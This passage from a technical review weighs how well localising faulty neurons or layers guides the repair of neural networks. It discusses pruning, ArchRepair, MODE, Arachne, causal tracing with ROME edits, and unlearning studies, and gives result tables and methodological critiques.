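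A random control can also look better than targeted pruning if researchers measure only the unwanted behaviour. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads reduced the amount of training text that models could repeat word for word. On one test, GPT-2-XL repeated 473 sequences after targeted pruning and 330 after random pruning. But random pruning severely damaged the model's general ability, and in a related test it reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%. The targeted method chose heads that the model didn't need for its ordinary task, so its success doesn't show that those heads stored the memorised text.

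General measures can also miss damage. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that pruning can silence a circuit or reverse its effect while other parts of the model hide the loss. A model with a reversed circuit sometimes looked less damaged when judged by perplexity, and checking that the circuit's components were still present did not reveal the reversal either.

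These experiments select components associated with a behaviour. They do not search for groups of components whose joint activity separates wrong answers from right ones, so they do not show whether such groups would make better targets.

### Acting only when the whole group is active

A conditional intervention could avoid some of this damage. For the example network, an engineer could add a unit that calculates

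c = ReLU(a1 + b2 − 1).

If active neurons have a value of 1 and inactive ones 0, c is 1 when a1 and b2 are both active and 0 otherwise. A negative weight from c to the "cat" score would lower that score on F1 to F4 and leave it unchanged on P1 to P6.

However, all ten photographs show dogs. Real cats might also activate a1 and b2 together, and the new unit would then lower the score for "cat" when "cat" is the right answer. Before using the intervention, the engineer would have to measure the pair's support on correctly labelled cats. If the support were high, the pair would indicate that the network is going to answer "cat" rather than that it is going to make a mistake.

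Nobody seems to have tried this with a mined error sub-network, but researchers have used similar interventions to make models forget particular information (unlearning). The survey *SoK* (2025) describes GRUN, a method that uses a gate to control how strongly it changes the model's internal representation. Another method adjusts the strength of its intervention according to how similar the input is to the information being forgotten. Both could leave the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs almost unchanged, provided the gate or similarity measure is accurate.

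Whether a repair strengthens or weakens a neuron also matters. *Fairness Pruning* locates neurons associated with demographic bias and sets them to zero. Its planned next step is to separate neurons that amplify the bias from those that restrain it, since "blind zeroing" treats both the same. Zeroing an error sub-network could have the same problem, because a neuron that is active on errors may be pushing towards the right answer.

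### Repairing a vulnerable block

Qi, Wang and colleagues' *ArchRepair* changes both the weights and the structure of one block, a group of neighbouring layers. To choose the block, it calculates every neuron's Tarantula score and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which is larger when the neuron's effect on the loss for failing inputs is further from the average. It then picks the block with the most of the highest-scoring neurons.

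The chosen block becomes a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and each edge is an operation. There are six options for an edge: no connection, passing the result on unchanged, two kinds of pooling (which summarise neighbouring values) and two kinds of convolution. At first, every edge uses a weighted mixture of all six. An operation with a structure parameter α gets the weight

exp(α) / (sum of exp(α) over all the operations).

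With only three operations, whose parameters were 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The method alternates between training the ordinary weights and training the structure parameters, using separate data for each. It then keeps the operation with the largest share on each edge and trains the weights again.

To check the localisation, Qi and colleagues repaired each block of two ResNet-family networks in turn. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with suspicious neurons counted among roughly the top 50.

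| Block repaired | ResNet-18, suspicious neurons | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-50, suspicious neurons | ResNet-50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | – | 85.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 85.4% | 4 | 82.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.4% | 8 | 84.3% |
| 3 | 17 | 85.1% | 42 | 89.6% |
| 4 | 24 | 88.3% | 0 | 87.3% |

In both networks, the best block to repair was the one with the most suspicious neurons, and the same was true on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Repairing the wrong block could even reduce accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that localisation can guide a repair, although the scores ranked the other blocks poorly. For example, block 4 in ResNet-50 had no suspicious neurons but was the second-best choice.

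Qi and colleagues then compared ArchRepair with other tools on six networks and four image collections. The gains below are averages calculated from their results for the 24 combinations. Each corrupted image had one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog or low contrast.

| Tool | What it changes | Gain on ordinary images | Gain on corrupted images | Time per 100 training epochs on CIFAR-10 |
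|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODE | Suspicious neurons, by retraining | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 2 to 7 hours |
| Arachne | A few weights | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 2 to 7 hours |
| Few-Shot | Whole network | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 27 to 48 hours |
| DeepRepair | Whole network | 1.9 points | 2.2 points | 49 to 72 hours |
| ArchRepair | One block and its structure | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 18 to 33 hours |

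ArchRepair has the largest average gains and takes at most about half as long as DeepRepair. Its advantage is smaller when the repair targets a known kind of corruption. When ArchRepair repaired ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for one kind of corruption at a time, average accuracy on that kind rose from 69.2% to 77.8%. Apricot, which adjusts weights using copies of the network trained on parts of the data, reached 77.0%, and Arachne reached 76.9%.

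The accuracy on ordinary images is hard to interpret. Each repair used 1,000 misclassified test images, which Qi and colleagues say they removed from the final test. But if a network is right on 85% of 10,000 images, removing 1,000 of its errors raises its accuracy to 94.4% without any repair. The reported accuracies after repair are lower, so they may refer to the full test set, including the images used in the repair. All the tools used the same procedure, so this affects the size of the gains more than the comparison between tools.

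Qi and colleagues also conclude that changing both structure and weights is better than changing weights alone. Their ablation experiment doesn't test this, because it compares repairing one layer with repairing one block, and both versions can change the structure. Testing it would require a comparison with a repair of the same block that uses the same training but keeps the original structure.

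### Retraining on selected inputs

Localisation can also help choose training data. Sohn and colleagues point out that DeepFault's synthesised images could be used this way, but the main experiments with those images tested whether they produce errors, not whether training on them prevents errors.

MODE provides more direct evidence. It compares a network's internal features on right and wrong answers, then retrains the network on images chosen based on those differences. When Usman and colleagues ran it on both of their digit networks, average accuracy rose by 0.37 points on the weaker one and fell by 0.40 points on the stronger one, which did not improve in any of ten runs. These results and the average gain of 0.3 points in the comparison by Qi and colleagues suggest that such retraining can help slightly but not reliably. Neither test included retraining on the same number of randomly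 selected images, which would show whether the selection helped.

### Whether localisation earns its cost

Fine-tuning the whole network is often more effective than repairing a small part of it. In a preliminary experiment, Qi and colleagues used ordinary training to adjust one neuron, one layer, one block or all the weights. They chose which neuron, layer or block to adjust by its gradients on 100 failing inputs. Training all the weights gave the highest accuracy in five of six cases. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 87.4%, while none of the local repairs exceeded 85.5%. It took about 40% longer than repairing a block. In the remaining case, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, training all the weights slightly lowered accuracy.

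Local repair has a clearer advantage when one particular mistake is urgent. Across 15 combinations of network and mistake, Arachne fixed 61.3% of the targeted errors in new images, usually in a few minutes, while Apricot fixed 10.2% and took hours. Retraining only the weights that Arachne had located fixed almost none, so Arachne's method of changing the weights mattered as well as their location. Its repairs lowered overall accuracy by an average of about 0.8 points. Sohn and colleagues did not compare Arachne with fine-tuning every weight directly on the failing inputs.

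Local repair can be slow. NNrepair took 15 to 60 minutes per class to prepare the solver's conditions. Running all ten repaired versions of a hidden layer side by side also made a digit-recognition network 7.8 times slower, although merging the versions into one network avoided the slowdown.

### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic doubt about whether the layer that appears to store a fact is also the best layer to edit. They tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

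They located each fact with causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and calculate

(probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise).

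If restoring the layers raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54. A high value suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

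Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. That would leave little variation for tracing to explain. The practical conclusion still holds, because if nearly any layer can be edited, there is little need to find the one that stores the fact.

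Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results were most closely related to success when the edit, like tracing, aimed to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better. An error sub-network identified with one kind of intervention could likewise be a poor guide to repairing the network with another.

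### Later replies

Some later studies found that better localisation does help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Editing the second kind can fail when a question has a different format, because the model can still look up the fact and express it by another route. Editing the lookup components was more robust to such changes and to attempts to teach the model the fact again. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), selecting individual neurons reduced unwanted changes to other facts without lowering the success rate of the edits. Both results suggest that researchers should judge localisation by an edit's side effects and durability as well as its success.

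Other studies also raise doubts about relying on localisation. *SoK* describes a controlled experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model removed information just as well as changing those chosen by localisation. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits can move during training, especially those that depend on attention. A circuit located before a repair may therefore be a poor guide to that repair's later steps.

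This debate is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another only measures whether the two agree. In its test, researchers place information in chosen weights, so they know the correct location in advance. Arachne's test with a damaged weight follows the same principle.

Even a correct location may not show which intervention will work best. In a controlled experiment in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers could accurately locate information they had inserted, but this did not predict which intervention would remove it best. The best choice of weights also depended on the training objective and the type of information.

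None of these studies tested groups of neurons that are active together on errors, and repairing an error is different from replacing a fact. A comparable experiment would start from one set of failing inputs and try four repairs: changing the mined group, changing a random group of the same size, intervening only when the mined group is active, and fine-tuning the whole network. The researchers would then count how many errors each repair fixes and how many correct answers it breaks on new inputs.
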